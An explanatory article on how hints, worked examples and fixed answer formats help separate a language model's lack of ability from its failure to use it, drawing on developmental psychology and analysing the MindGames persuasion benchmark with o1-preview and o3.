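# Hints, worked examples and fixed answer formats as tests of why a language model fails a task

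## Failing a task, lacking an ability and not using it

When a language model fails a task, the score alone does not show why. Researchers look for the reason by running the task again with a hint, a worked example or a list of moves to choose from. A model that succeeds with a little help probably already had most of what the task needs, while one that still fails with a lot of help is probably missing something more basic.

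Suppose a model has to win another player over to one of several proposals, as in a persuasion game that researchers have built. The other player has preferences and knows only some of the facts about the proposals. The model may ask about both but never does. It argues at length for one proposal, and the other player picks a different one. We can't tell from the transcript whether the model couldn't work out which question would be useful, couldn't use the answer, or could have done both if instructed but nothing in the task as written prompted it to.

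A capability failure occurs when a model cannot do something the task requires, even when told to do it. An initiative failure occurs when the model skips a needed step but takes it when told. "Initiative" here describes only behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model has a will. One more line of instructions can fix an initiative failure, while a capability failure needs further training, a tool or a different model. Both can occur in one task, as when a model asks no questions until told to and then asks poor ones, so the labels fit single steps better than whole tasks.

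Lacking an ability and not using it do not cover every case. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states or computes the right choice and then makes another. It includes both as possible explanations, but adds a third, in which the model represents the relevant facts internally but that representation is not connected to its choice of action.

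### Competence and performance

The distinction between lacking an ability and failing to use it is much older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the rules of a language, which would in principle let them form and understand any sentence in it. Performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and most get lost in a sentence that puts one clause inside another inside a third. They know how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses nest, but make these mistakes because their memory and attention are limited. An English speaker who knows no Mandarin fails to follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge itself.

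Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that anyone who compares people with machines should distinguish failing a task from lacking the ability it is meant to test. He starts with psychologists who study infants and animals, who have long had to deal with this problem. Babies drop their toys with no sign of concern about where the toys will go, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. They showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

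The same procedure can confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might be the only reason. So researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack linguistic competence.

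Firestone applied this reasoning mostly to image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Many of them can choose only from a fixed set of labels, and some label a patch of meaningless stripes a crossword puzzle with high confidence. No person would say that unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, they agreed with the machine's label more often than chance. At least some of the apparent gap between human and machine vision had come from the answer format.

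A different example from Firestone is closer to an initiative failure. Many networks that saw a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant called it an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the category, and those networks classified by shape. Firestone concluded that the networks had been able to use shape all along but did not do so until their environment favored it. But training alters a network, so the experiment may have created the ability rather than uncovered it. Tests that change only the text a language model receives largely avoid this problem, because the model stays the same across versions of the text.

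Firestone also described a failure that he could not explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. People and networks had the same answer options, so a restricted choice of labels could not explain the result. Firestone took it as evidence of a deep difference between them.

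Van Duijn and colleagues list several things that can lower a language model's score even when it has the ability being tested, including the format of the question, the length of the text and restrictions on the output. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required form but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people are often unequal, because human participants tend to get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question. Van Duijn and colleagues warn researchers against both reading human traits into a model's output too easily and dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

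An initiative failure is one kind of performance failure, but it differs from the kind Chomsky had in mind, in which speakers try to do the right thing and run out of memory. In an initiative failure, nothing prevents the model from taking the step, but it doesn't take it, like a person who could follow the long sentence with pencil and paper but doesn't think to pick them up. Format problems are different from both. For example, a model may ask exactly the right question in a form that the harness (the software that controls the model's input, tools and memory) cannot process, and it would be wrong to count that as a missing ability or a lack of initiative.

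### The general and the tumour

Psychologists used hints to separate these cases long before anyone tried them on a language model. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a doctor must treat a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. One good solution is to send several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they add up to full strength only where they meet, at the tumour.

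Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress from every side at the same moment. The same strategy solves the medical problem. Some students got a hint that an earlier story might help, but no explanation of how the story and the problem correspond.

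| What the students had | Number of students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story in front of them, with hint | 47 | 76% |
| Story memorised among two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story memorised among two others, with hint | 12 | 92% |
| Story as the only one memorised, before the hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same 37 students, after the hint | 37 | 76% |

The clearest comparison is between the two groups that memorised three stories. Gick and Holyoak assigned students to these groups at random and tested their recall of the general's story. The group with the hint recalled an average of 32 of its 43 statements, and the group without it recalled 34. Both groups therefore knew the story, but 12 of the 15 students without the hint said afterwards that using it had not occurred to them. That group's 20% success rate overstates how many used the story, because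 two of the three students who succeeded gave incomplete answers and reported that they had not considered the stories. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 3 of 15 students succeeding without the hint and 11 of 12 with it.

The hint mattered less when the story came alone, as the last two rows show, though Gick and Holyoak could not establish statistically that the other two stories had made the difference. About a quarter of these students never found the solution, even after the hint. They still had to match armies to rays and roads to directions for themselves, so noticing the story was not their only obstacle.

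How much a hint helps depends on the example it points to. In another version of the story, the general splits his army for a parade to impress a dictator, not for an attack. The paragraph describing his solution was almost identical, but the problem it solved no longer resembled the doctor's. With the same hint, 49% of students who read this version found the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read the original. Students who had read about the attack also proposed fewer other solutions, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for those with no story. A strong example seems to crowd out alternatives, though this matters little when the example is right.

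The design became standard in research on analogy, where Novick and Holyoak (1991) call it the "hint/no-hint paradigm". Pedone (2001) summarizes Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments: about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it with a story from a distant subject, and roughly another 50% solved it once they were told to use the story. By these figures, more people failed to notice that the story could help than failed to use it even when told to.

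### Children who do not rehearse

The developmental psychologist John Flavell studied a similar question in children. Adults who must remember a short list usually repeat it to themselves, and in 1966 Flavell, Beach and Chinsky tested whether children do so without being told. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, and the child then had to point to the same ones in the same order. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds under a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an experimenter who had practised lip-reading watched for the names of the pictures. The task neither required nor forbade speech. There were 60 children, 20 in each of three age groups. Eighteen of the five-year-olds never named a picture during the memory trials, compared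 with three of the ten-year-olds.

This alone does not separate the two explanations, since the younger children might have been unable to rehearse or to benefit from it. In 1967, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell told children who had not rehearsed to do so, and these children then remembered more. When rehearsing was optional again, many of them stopped.

Flavell called this pattern production deficiency. In *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, Brown and DeLoache (1977) define it as a child's failure to spontaneously produce a suitable memory aid that the child can use after training, and that then improves performance. They contrast it with a mediational deficiency, in which the child produces the aid, unprompted or on instruction, but performs no better. The idea of an initiative failure comes directly from production deficiency. A mediational deficiency is closer to a capability failure,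 although the child does take the step when told. Because the step doesn't improve the score, an experimenter who looked only at the score could not tell this child from one who ignored the instruction. Brown and DeLoache add that psychologists had rarely documented mediational deficiencies, probably because they had studied so few strategies.

How much prompting children need also varies with age. Corsini, Pick and Flavell (1968), in *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children*, gave 40 kindergarten children and 40 first graders a memory task and something that could help them remember, then suggested using it either weakly or strongly. The kindergarten children needed the stronger suggestion. In the experiment behind the thesis *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, even preschoolers rehearsed when adults encouraged them to, and rehearsing between seeing pictures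 and recalling them improved their memory. Initiative in this sense is a matter of degree, and the weakest hint that works is a rough measure of it.

The proportion of children who are non-producers is less certain than the first experiment suggested. Elliott and colleagues repeated it in 17 laboratories. They too found that older children spoke more, and that five- and six-year-olds who spoke remembered more than those who did not. But only 53 of their 220 five-year-olds (24%) never named a picture, compared with 90% in 1966. Part of the drop may be because the replication gave each child sixteen trials in which to speak, while the original gave six, so a child had to stay silent for longer to count as never speaking. Any claim that a model "never" takes a step likewise depends on how many chances it was given.

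Brown and DeLoache criticized the whole line of research more harshly, because the usual experiment records only whether a child uses the one strategy the researcher has in mind. It doesn't show what the other children do instead, so researchers end up describing them by what they lack. Counting the questions a model fails to ask has the same weakness unless someone also reads what the model wrote.

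A similar split between ability and spontaneous use appears in language models, though the evidence is slight. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 300 short stories and pieces of practical advice, and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence resolved a problem. The same models supplied such solutions in 80% to 87% of attempts when asked directly for examples. However, one person did all the classifying and counted doubtful cases as "absent", and listing miracles is easier than building a story around one. Leaving miracles out was also not a failure, since none of the story or advice tasks called for one. The study does show that the absence of something from a model's ordinary output is poor evidence that the model cannot produce it.

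### Kinds of help, from least to most explicit

With a language model, most of this help goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A prompt can hold instructions, a description of the situation, a record of earlier moves and worked examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt and applies it to a new case. The model's internal settings do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Unlike a child, who may keep rehearsing after the lesson, a model that gets the same task in a new conversation, with no hint in the prompt and no stored notes, starts again from where it was before the help.

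Chain of thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Shigemura notes that Wei and colleagues found that prompting for these steps considerably raises scores on reasoning problems. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of working before they answer, so they do this without being asked.

The default version is the task as first given, without extra help. A task variant changes one feature of the instructions, context or answer format, and researchers compare each variant with the default. The variants below run roughly from the least explicit help to the most, though a hint that spells out the full method gives away more than a menu does. The examples return to the model that has to win another player over.

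1. A neutral rewording gives the same instructions in different words and adds no advice. It removes only the dependence on one particular phrasing and leaves the entire task to the model. It is useful mainly as a control: if rewording alone raises the score by ten points, a rise of ten points after a hint means little.

2. A hint is added text that points to a useful step or fact. It can be as thin as "a solution exists" or as full as the complete method. "Find out what the other player wants before you argue" removes the need to think of asking. The model still has to choose the questions, interpret the replies and build a case on them.

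3. An example game is a complete, well-played game that the model sees in the prompt before it plays its own. It removes the need to devise a plan from nothing, and it shows what a good move looks like in practice. The model still has to carry the plan over to a player with different preferences. Success after an example game is harder to interpret than success after a short hint, because the example may have taught the model something it could not do before. It may also have conveyed little beyond the expected form: Shigemura cites work by Min and colleagues in which the format of examples often mattered more than their content.

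4. A fixed menu of actions is a constrained output format, a rule that the model must answer in a set structure or choose from listed actions. If "ask what the player wants" is on the list, the model no longer has to come up with that move or put it into words, and only the choice remains. The menu can also add a difficulty. As with the image classifiers and their labels, a sensible response that is not on the list becomes impossible.

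5. Supplying the needed information outright means that the prompt states what the other player wants and already knows. This removes the need to notice the gap, to ask and to make sense of the reply. The model has only to select the facts that would persuade this particular player. If it still chooses badly with everything in front of it, a lack of initiative in asking cannot be the whole explanation.

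## A persuasion game in four modified versions

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the persuasion game, MindGames, to test theory of mind, which is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. The usual tests involve predicting what someone will do. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the test-taker predicts where she will look for it. Language models often get this right, but they could do so by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

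People also use theory of mind to change what others think and feel, for example when choosing how to cheer up someone who has been stuck in traffic (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022, *Planning with Theory of Mind*). MindGames tests whether a player can plan in this way. Most models did badly, so Moore and colleagues ran four variants of the task to find out why.

### The rules

Two players discuss three policy proposals. The persuader is a person or a language model, and the target is a program with scripted replies. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, so each game has nine facts. In one cover story, the proposals concern AI policy, and the attributes are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The other stories are about the Moon, ocean energy, schools, and meat in a school canteen. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute,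 and it chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the facts it knows.

The persuader knows all nine facts, while the target lacks four of them. The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters each to persuade the target to choose one particular proposal. A disclosure tells the target a fact about a proposal, which the target believes and repeats back. An appeal asks what the target knows or wants, and the target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. If a message contains neither, the target replies that it is a perfectly rational agent and will choose the best proposal given what it knows.

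The language model GPT-4o labels any disclosures and appeals in each message, and a script then produces the reply. Only facts, not rhetoric, therefore affect the target.

Moore and colleagues used a program to generate games in which the obvious strategies fail. The target at first prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If it learns everything, it switches to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and none of those that would lead it to choose a different proposal. Praising the persuader's proposal is never enough, because one of the two facts concerns a rival.

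The game has two conditions. In REVEALED, the persuader can see what the target likes and which facts it already has, and a single well-chosen message can win. In HIDDEN, the persuader sees neither and has to find out. Two questions would be enough, one about what the target knows and one about what it likes, which leaves six messages for persuasion.

### A worked game

The attributes are x, y and z. The target likes x and y equally and is indifferent to z. A rise in x or y counts as +1, a fall as −1, and no effect as 0. Facts the target does not know add nothing to its total. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

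| Proposal | Effect on x | Effect on y | Total at the start | Total after learning A's x and C's y | Total after learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 (hidden) | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1 (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start the target knows one good thing about C and nothing good about A or B, so it chooses C. If the persuader discloses that A raises x and that C lowers y, A leads by one point. If the persuader discloses everything, B wins with two points.

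Both disclosures are necessary. The first alone ties A with C, and in a tie the target stays with the proposal it preferred earlier. The second alone leaves all three proposals tied at zero, so the target again stays with C.

The persuader also has to know what the target likes. If this target disliked x, the news that A raises x would count against A. In HIDDEN, a persuader who doesn't ask has to guess which facts will help.

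### What luck would achieve

Moore and colleagues estimated the success rate expected by chance by calculating how often a persuader would win by disclosing facts at random, possibly repeating some. Having three proposals doesn't make this rate one in three, because the games start with the target against the persuader and random disclosures often make things worse.

Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. A random disclosure avoids both harmful facts with probability 7/9, so n random disclosures all avoid them with probability (7/9)ⁿ.

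Suppose they do. Each disclosure is then equally likely to be any of the seven other facts. The chance that a given needed fact never comes up is (6/7)ⁿ, and the chance that neither comes up is (5/7)ⁿ. Adding (6/7)ⁿ for each needed fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so the chance that at least one is missing is 2(6/7)ⁿ − (5/7)ⁿ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that both needed facts come up, and multiplying by the chance of avoiding the harmful ones gives the chance of winning:

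P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

With two disclosures this is about 2.5%, because both have to be right. With ten it is about 4.9%, because the disclosures usually include a harmful fact. The maximum is 7.5%, at six disclosures, where the two factors are about 0.221 and 0.340. Moore and colleagues used a higher baseline of 10% for their statistical tests.

Even 10% may be slightly low for some games. The formula counts a game as lost if either harmful fact is disclosed, but in the worked game one fact about B only brings B level with A, so a target that has already switched to A stays there. Counting those cases as wins raises the chance of success with six random disclosures to about 12%, so a score a little above 10% is weak evidence of skill.

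### People and models without extra help

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played up to five games and earned a $1 bonus for each win. In total, they played 202 games in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED.

Five models played 200 games in each condition. Two of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. The other three, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, are not, but the prompt asked all five to write a short plan before each message.

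| Persuader | Success in REVEALED | Success in HIDDEN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 10% to 20%, depending on the figures used |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 70% | similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and both Llama models | 20% or less | similar to o1-preview |

o1-preview did far better when it could see the target's preferences, but people did no better, and the difference between their two scores could be chance. Some people never won, and others won every game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble reading and understanding the instructions.

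Part of the explanation is that the models rarely asked the target what it knew and liked. People asked about all of this in about 40% of games, while the models did so in between 0% and 23%. In its first message in HIDDEN, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, it disclosed so much that the target settled permanently on the wrong proposal, which almost never happened in REVEALED. People's success rate in HIDDEN rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about as well after one message as after eight.

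One HIDDEN game that Moore and colleagues print in full shows the pattern. o1-preview opened with three facts about its own proposal and kept arguing for it until the target switched to that proposal after the fifth message. It did not ask which attributes mattered to the target until the seventh message. The model could write the question, but by then the answer was no longer useful. The 300-character limit cut off two of its eight messages in the middle of a closing question, so a count of its complete questions would slightly understate how much it tried to ask.

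People had an advantage because they could remember earlier games, whereas the models started every game with no record of previous ones. Some people lost their first game and then began to win, so practice seems to have helped them. Their earlier games served as examples, although not necessarily good ones.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for o1-preview's success rate in HIDDEN. The model gained 68 points in REVEALED to reach 78%, which implies 10% in HIDDEN. People, at 29%, beat it by 11 points, which implies 18%. The discussion of the variants gives 20%. The 10% is probably a mistake, because the z-scores reported for both comparisons (the differences measured in standard errors) fit a success rate of 17% or 18%.

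This affects whether o1-preview did better than chance. Moore and colleagues report that its score was not significantly above the 10% baseline, but a score of 18% over 200 games normally would be. Their test allowed for differences between the five cover stories, which may have widened the margin of error. *Mind Games*, a summary posted with the code under the account name jlcmoore, describes o1 as doing "decently well" in HIDDEN although it very rarely asked about the target's beliefs or preferences. The variants are easier to interpret because the largest gains are big whichever starting figure is right.

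### What each variant added

Moore and colleagues ran all four variants in HIDDEN, with models only. Each model played 20 games in each.

The non-mental variant replaces the other person with an employer's automated screening system. The persuader is now a scientist whose experiments use and produce rare metals, and the system has to approve each experiment. The instructions refer to a "system" instead of another player and avoid words such as "think" and "believe". They still mention that the system may not have all the information and may want more or less of any metal, but they don't advise asking about either. The variant is therefore close to a neutral rewording, except that it also changes the story.

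The add-hint variant adds a paragraph of possible moves. The first is to disclose facts the other player lacks. The others are to ask the other player how much it likes an attribute, what it knows about a proposal or which proposal it prefers, with a note to expect truthful answers. The paragraph doesn't include advice to ask before disclosing or a warning that disclosing everything loses.

The perfect-game variant shows the model an example game in which a scripted persuader asks the target about its knowledge and preferences, then discloses only the facts needed to win. The model's own game has the same cover story but different facts and preferences, so the model can't copy the winning disclosures.

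In the discrete-game variant, the model fills in a structured form on each turn instead of writing free text. It can choose any combination of four moves: ask what the target likes, ask what the target knows, ask which proposal the target prefers, and disclose facts. The prompt explains each move and gives an example of the target's reply.

| Variant | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o and both Llama models |
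|---|---|---|---|
| Default | won about 20% | similar | similar |
| Non-mental | asked more, no reported gain in wins | no increase in asking or wins | asked more, won no more often |
| Add-hint | asked more, won no more often | no increase in asking or wins | asked more, won no more often |
| Perfect-game | asked much more, won about 60% | no increase in asking or wins | asked more, won no more often |
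| Discrete-game | asked much more, won about 80% | asked more and won more | asked more, won no more often |

"Asked more" here means the model asked about all of the target's knowledge and preferences in a larger share of games. That share rose as high as 100% among the non-reasoning models.

### Different faults in different models

To win in HIDDEN, a persuader has to get the information and then work out which facts to disclose. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later called these steps eliciting and computing in discussing a newer model with the same pattern in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. REVEALED removes the first step, so a model's score there shows roughly how well it would do in HIDDEN if it asked for everything it needed.

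By this measure, o1-preview's main problem was failing to ask questions unprompted. It won 78% of games when it had the information from the start and about 80% when the menu offered it the questions, so it seems to have used the answers about as well as information it was given. This looks like an initiative failure, similar to that of the children who remembered more once an adult told them to rehearse.

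GPT-4o and the Llama models had a different problem. They asked more in every variant but never won more often. They won no more than 20% of games even in REVEALED, where they had nothing to find out, so better questions could not have helped them much. They are closer to the children whom Brown and DeLoache described as having a mediational deficiency, who use the memory aid but remember no better. Misread messages can't explain their losses in the menu variant, because it didn't use a classifier to interpret what they said to the target.

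DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of its REVEALED games, so it could compute nearly as well as o1-preview. But only the menu made it ask more; the hint and the example game did not. It may have the same fault as o1-preview and need a stronger prompt, as the kindergarten children needed a stronger suggestion than the first graders. Or it may have trouble carrying out a plan in free conversation. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

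The default scores in HIDDEN alone would have suggested that all five models had much the same weakness. The variants would have seemed to fix the non-reasoning models if a researcher had counted only questions.

### Other explanations for the gains

With a hint suggesting that it ask, o1-preview asked about everything in more games, but Moore and colleagues report that prompting models to ask didn't improve their performance. This result is the hardest to explain if o1-preview's only fault was failing to ask, because the hint should then have been enough.

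Timing could explain this. The target never forgets a fact, so a question asked after a careless disclosure may come too late, as the printed game suggests. The measure of asking records whether a model asked about everything, but not when. The hint also mentions disclosing before asking, and only describes what the persuader "might" do. Moore and colleagues did not report using a firmer instruction, such as "ask about the other player's knowledge and preferences before you disclose anything", which would have been a better test of an initiative failure.

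The example game shows both the right order and restraint in disclosure. In the default version, o1-preview asked too little and disclosed too much. The example corrects both mistakes, so the model's gain might come partly from disclosing less. However, o1-preview rarely disclosed too much in REVEALED, so it could already hold back when it was given the target's preferences.

The menu changed the most at once:

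- It lists the useful questions.
- It explains what the replies will look like and how the target breaks ties. The default instructions don't mention the tie rule.
- It turns likes, dislikes and effects into numbers, which makes the game look more like an arithmetic puzzle than a conversation.
- It sends the model's moves straight to the target, without GPT-4o to interpret them.

GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled messages. For their later paper, Moore and colleagues had a person check its labels on 74 messages from human persuaders and a newer model. GPT-4o had missed three of the 17 messages that the person found to contain appeals, and eight of the 34 found to contain disclosures. It wrongly reported an appeal once and never wrongly reported a disclosure. Missing an appeal matters because the target then answers the persuader's question with a stock reply, and the persuader learns nothing.

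Classifier errors still can't explain most of o1-preview's low score. The classifier also labelled messages in REVEALED, where o1-preview won 78% of games, so missed disclosures were not a serious obstacle. Missed appeals would matter only in HIDDEN, and a miss rate of three in 17 is too low to account for how seldom o1-preview asked. The printed game also shows o1-preview arguing instead of asking, regardless of the labels.

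The added explanations are harder to rule out as a cause of the gain. To separate their effect from that of the menu, researchers could put the same explanations in the prompt and let the model reply in ordinary sentences. If o1-preview still won 80% of its games, knowing the rules better would explain the gain, but if it fell back to 20%, the menu would. Moore and colleagues did not run this version, so the 80% result shows that the combined changes work but not which of them caused the gain.

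With 20 games per variant, the example game's 60% is 12 wins and the menu's 80% is 16, a difference too small to show that the menu works better. The rise from about 20% to either figure is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The small samples matter more for the variants that showed no change. A model whose true success rate had risen from 10% to 25% would still win two or fewer of 20 games about 9% of the time, so these tests could have missed a modest improvement.

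People did not play the variants, but a menu or an example game might have helped them too. Fewer than half of their games included the full set of questions, and they won only 22% of games in REVEALED. Until people play the variants, the human score of 29% is a fair comparison only for the default version.

### Is knowing to ask part of the ability?

Moore and colleagues argue that asking the right questions is essential to theory of mind, because it implies that the persuader has an accurate model of the target. Someone who understands that people choose according to what they know and want will see the need to find out both. A language model that doesn't ask probably doesn't represent other people in this way. On this view, the menu gives away part of the answer, so success with it doesn't demonstrate the ability the game was designed to measure. People received the same description of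 the game, without a menu, and many of them asked.

The variants also support the opposite view, that o1-preview had an ability it was not using. The menu lists questions, but not which two of the nine facts to disclose once the model has the answers. o1-preview had to work that out for a target with unfamiliar preferences, and it won 16 of 20 games. It probably couldn't have done this without some grasp of how beliefs and preferences lead to a choice.

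In reply, Moore and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that a persuader can win in REVEALED by matching the target's preferences to the available facts, on the assumption that targets pick whatever suits them best. They call this strategy associative and contrast it with a causal understanding of minds. The reply has some force against the menu version, where preferences are given as numbers. But the assumption that targets pick what suits them best is itself a simple causal account of choice, and it is correct for this target. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern of scores does not identify a single mechanism. Limits on planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what could also produce it, as could a mismatch with a target that is far less helpful than a normal conversation partner.

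Other researchers also distinguish between having an understanding and acting on it. Gu (2024), in *Applying theory of mind*, separates explicit theory of mind, knowing what others think, from applied theory of mind, using that knowledge in real situations. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind tests for language models are broken because they can't directly test how a model adapts to a new partner. They found that many open-source models were good at what they call literal theory of mind but struggled with functional theory of mind, which requires adapting to a partner's behaviour, even when the partner was very simple. In these terms, o1-preview failed at functional theory of mind in the default version, whatever the cause.

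Much of the disagreement is about what to call the ability. Moore and colleagues are right that o1-preview's default score falls short, and that score is the best guide to how the model will behave with an unfamiliar person and no special instructions. But calling the ability absent would mislead someone who wants to know whether a better prompt could fix the problem, which is what the variants test.

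Part of the dispute is factual. If asking reflects an understanding of what the persuader doesn't know, a model should ask when it lacks information and not when it already has it. The four variants can't test this because they all used HIDDEN, where asking is always right. A model that filled in every question on the menu out of habit would do as well as one that had noticed the gap. Running the menu version in REVEALED too would distinguish the two. Even people were not especially selective. They asked about everything roughly as often in REVEALED, where they could already see the answers, as in HIDDEN. They did ask fewer direct questions in REVEALED when Moore and colleagues excluded general ones such as "What is your preferred proposal?" from the count.

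Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, used a different game that does test this. Players read about people who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The player may then ask a character for information, tell a character something or pass, before someone has to name what is in one of the containers. The player loses half a point for asking or telling and nothing for passing. In some rounds the player has to give the answer but left the room before the others did, so the contents may have changed and the right move is to ask a teammate. In others the player saw the final state and should pass. A player who always asked, or never asked, would be right half the time.

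Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to choose a move without first writing out any reasoning, none did notably better than chance at recognising when they themselves lacked information, not even recent models that matched people at tracking what others knew. Having "ask" on a list of moves was therefore not enough. When the models could reason in writing first, several recent ones did as well as the human players. This supports Moore and colleagues' view that knowing when to ask is a separate skill, but it also shows that some newer models have that skill when they can reason first.

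Newer models can also plan around other people's beliefs when they don't need to ask questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters, some true and some false. The models could not talk to the characters and instead had to move people and objects between rooms so that each character saw only the events that would produce the intended beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more from one setting to another. Like the menu version of MindGames, this test supplies a fixed set of actions, in this case six. Unlike HIDDEN, it requires no questions, because the characters' beliefs depend only on what they see. GPT-5's success is therefore good evidence that a newer model can work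 out how to change what others believe, but the test does not measure whether the model would think to ask them what they want.

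## The persuasion game with a newer model and with human listeners

The four variants of MindGames gave the model extra help but did not change the other player, a scripted target. In February 2026, Moore and colleagues replaced o1-preview with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, and gave it no extra help. In two of their three experiments, they also replaced the scripted target with a person.

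They replaced the scripted target with people because it is a strange conversation partner. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people normally cooperate in conversation, for example by volunteering whatever is relevant, but the scripted target volunteers nothing. A model that learned from human conversation might expect the other player to object or explain, and lose because that never happens. A hint or a menu can't test this explanation, because the partner stays unhelpful. If the partner is the problem, the model should do better with a person, either because it asks them questions or because they volunteer the information without being asked.

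### Three experiments

The first experiment repeated the original game with o3 for about 200 games in each condition. The human scores come from the 124 people who played in 2025.

In the second, people played the target. They saw the same partial facts as the scripted target, along with assigned likes and dislikes, and earned $1 if they ended up with the proposal that best matched those preferences. The 152 participants played up to five games each, staying in the same role, persuader or target, throughout.

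The third experiment had 79 participants, and the targets followed their own preferences. The targets first answered a survey about whether they wanted each attribute to rise, fall or stay the same. In REVEALED, the persuader saw related survey answers. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target wanted.

| Target | Persuader | Success in HIDDEN | Success in REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
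| Scripted | People | 29% of 202 games | 22% of 199 |
| Scripted | o3 | 6% of about 200 | 65% of about 200 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Person with own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

### o3 against the scripted target

o3 had the same pattern of results as o1-preview, with many wins in REVEALED and few in HIDDEN. It won less often than o1-preview in both, so the newer model was no improvement. Its 6% in HIDDEN is about what luck would achieve. o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, and by the formula for chance, five random disclosures win 7.4% of games.

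The gaps between o3 and people, and between o3's two conditions, are large and remain significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study tests several hypotheses.

o3 did ask questions. It made an average of 4.7 appeals per HIDDEN game, compared with 6.1 for people. It differed more in how much it gave away, since people disclosed only 2.5 facts. It also asked more in HIDDEN than in REVEALED, where it made 3.3 appeals, so its questions depended to some extent on what it didn't know. People's appeals rose more, from 3.4 to 6.1.

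Moore and colleagues print one game that o3 lost even though it asked about the target's preferences. o3 opened with four facts and praised its proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the target disliked. It didn't ask the target about these effects until its fourth message, and after the target answered, it argued that faster development was good anyway. In its sixth message it disclosed three more facts. It then claimed that one effect was worth ten points and the others three, although effects in the game have no sizes.

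In that game, at least, o3 asked too late. Moore and colleagues did not test o3 with the example game or the menu, which could show how common this fault is and whether o3 can avoid it with help. Their supplement only reprints the 2025 results for the four variants. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for those variants with o3 or any later model.

### How reliable the results with people are

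Each human target chose a proposal before the first message. Moore and colleagues excluded the game if that choice didn't fit the target's assigned values or survey answers. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of the 370 with targets' own values.

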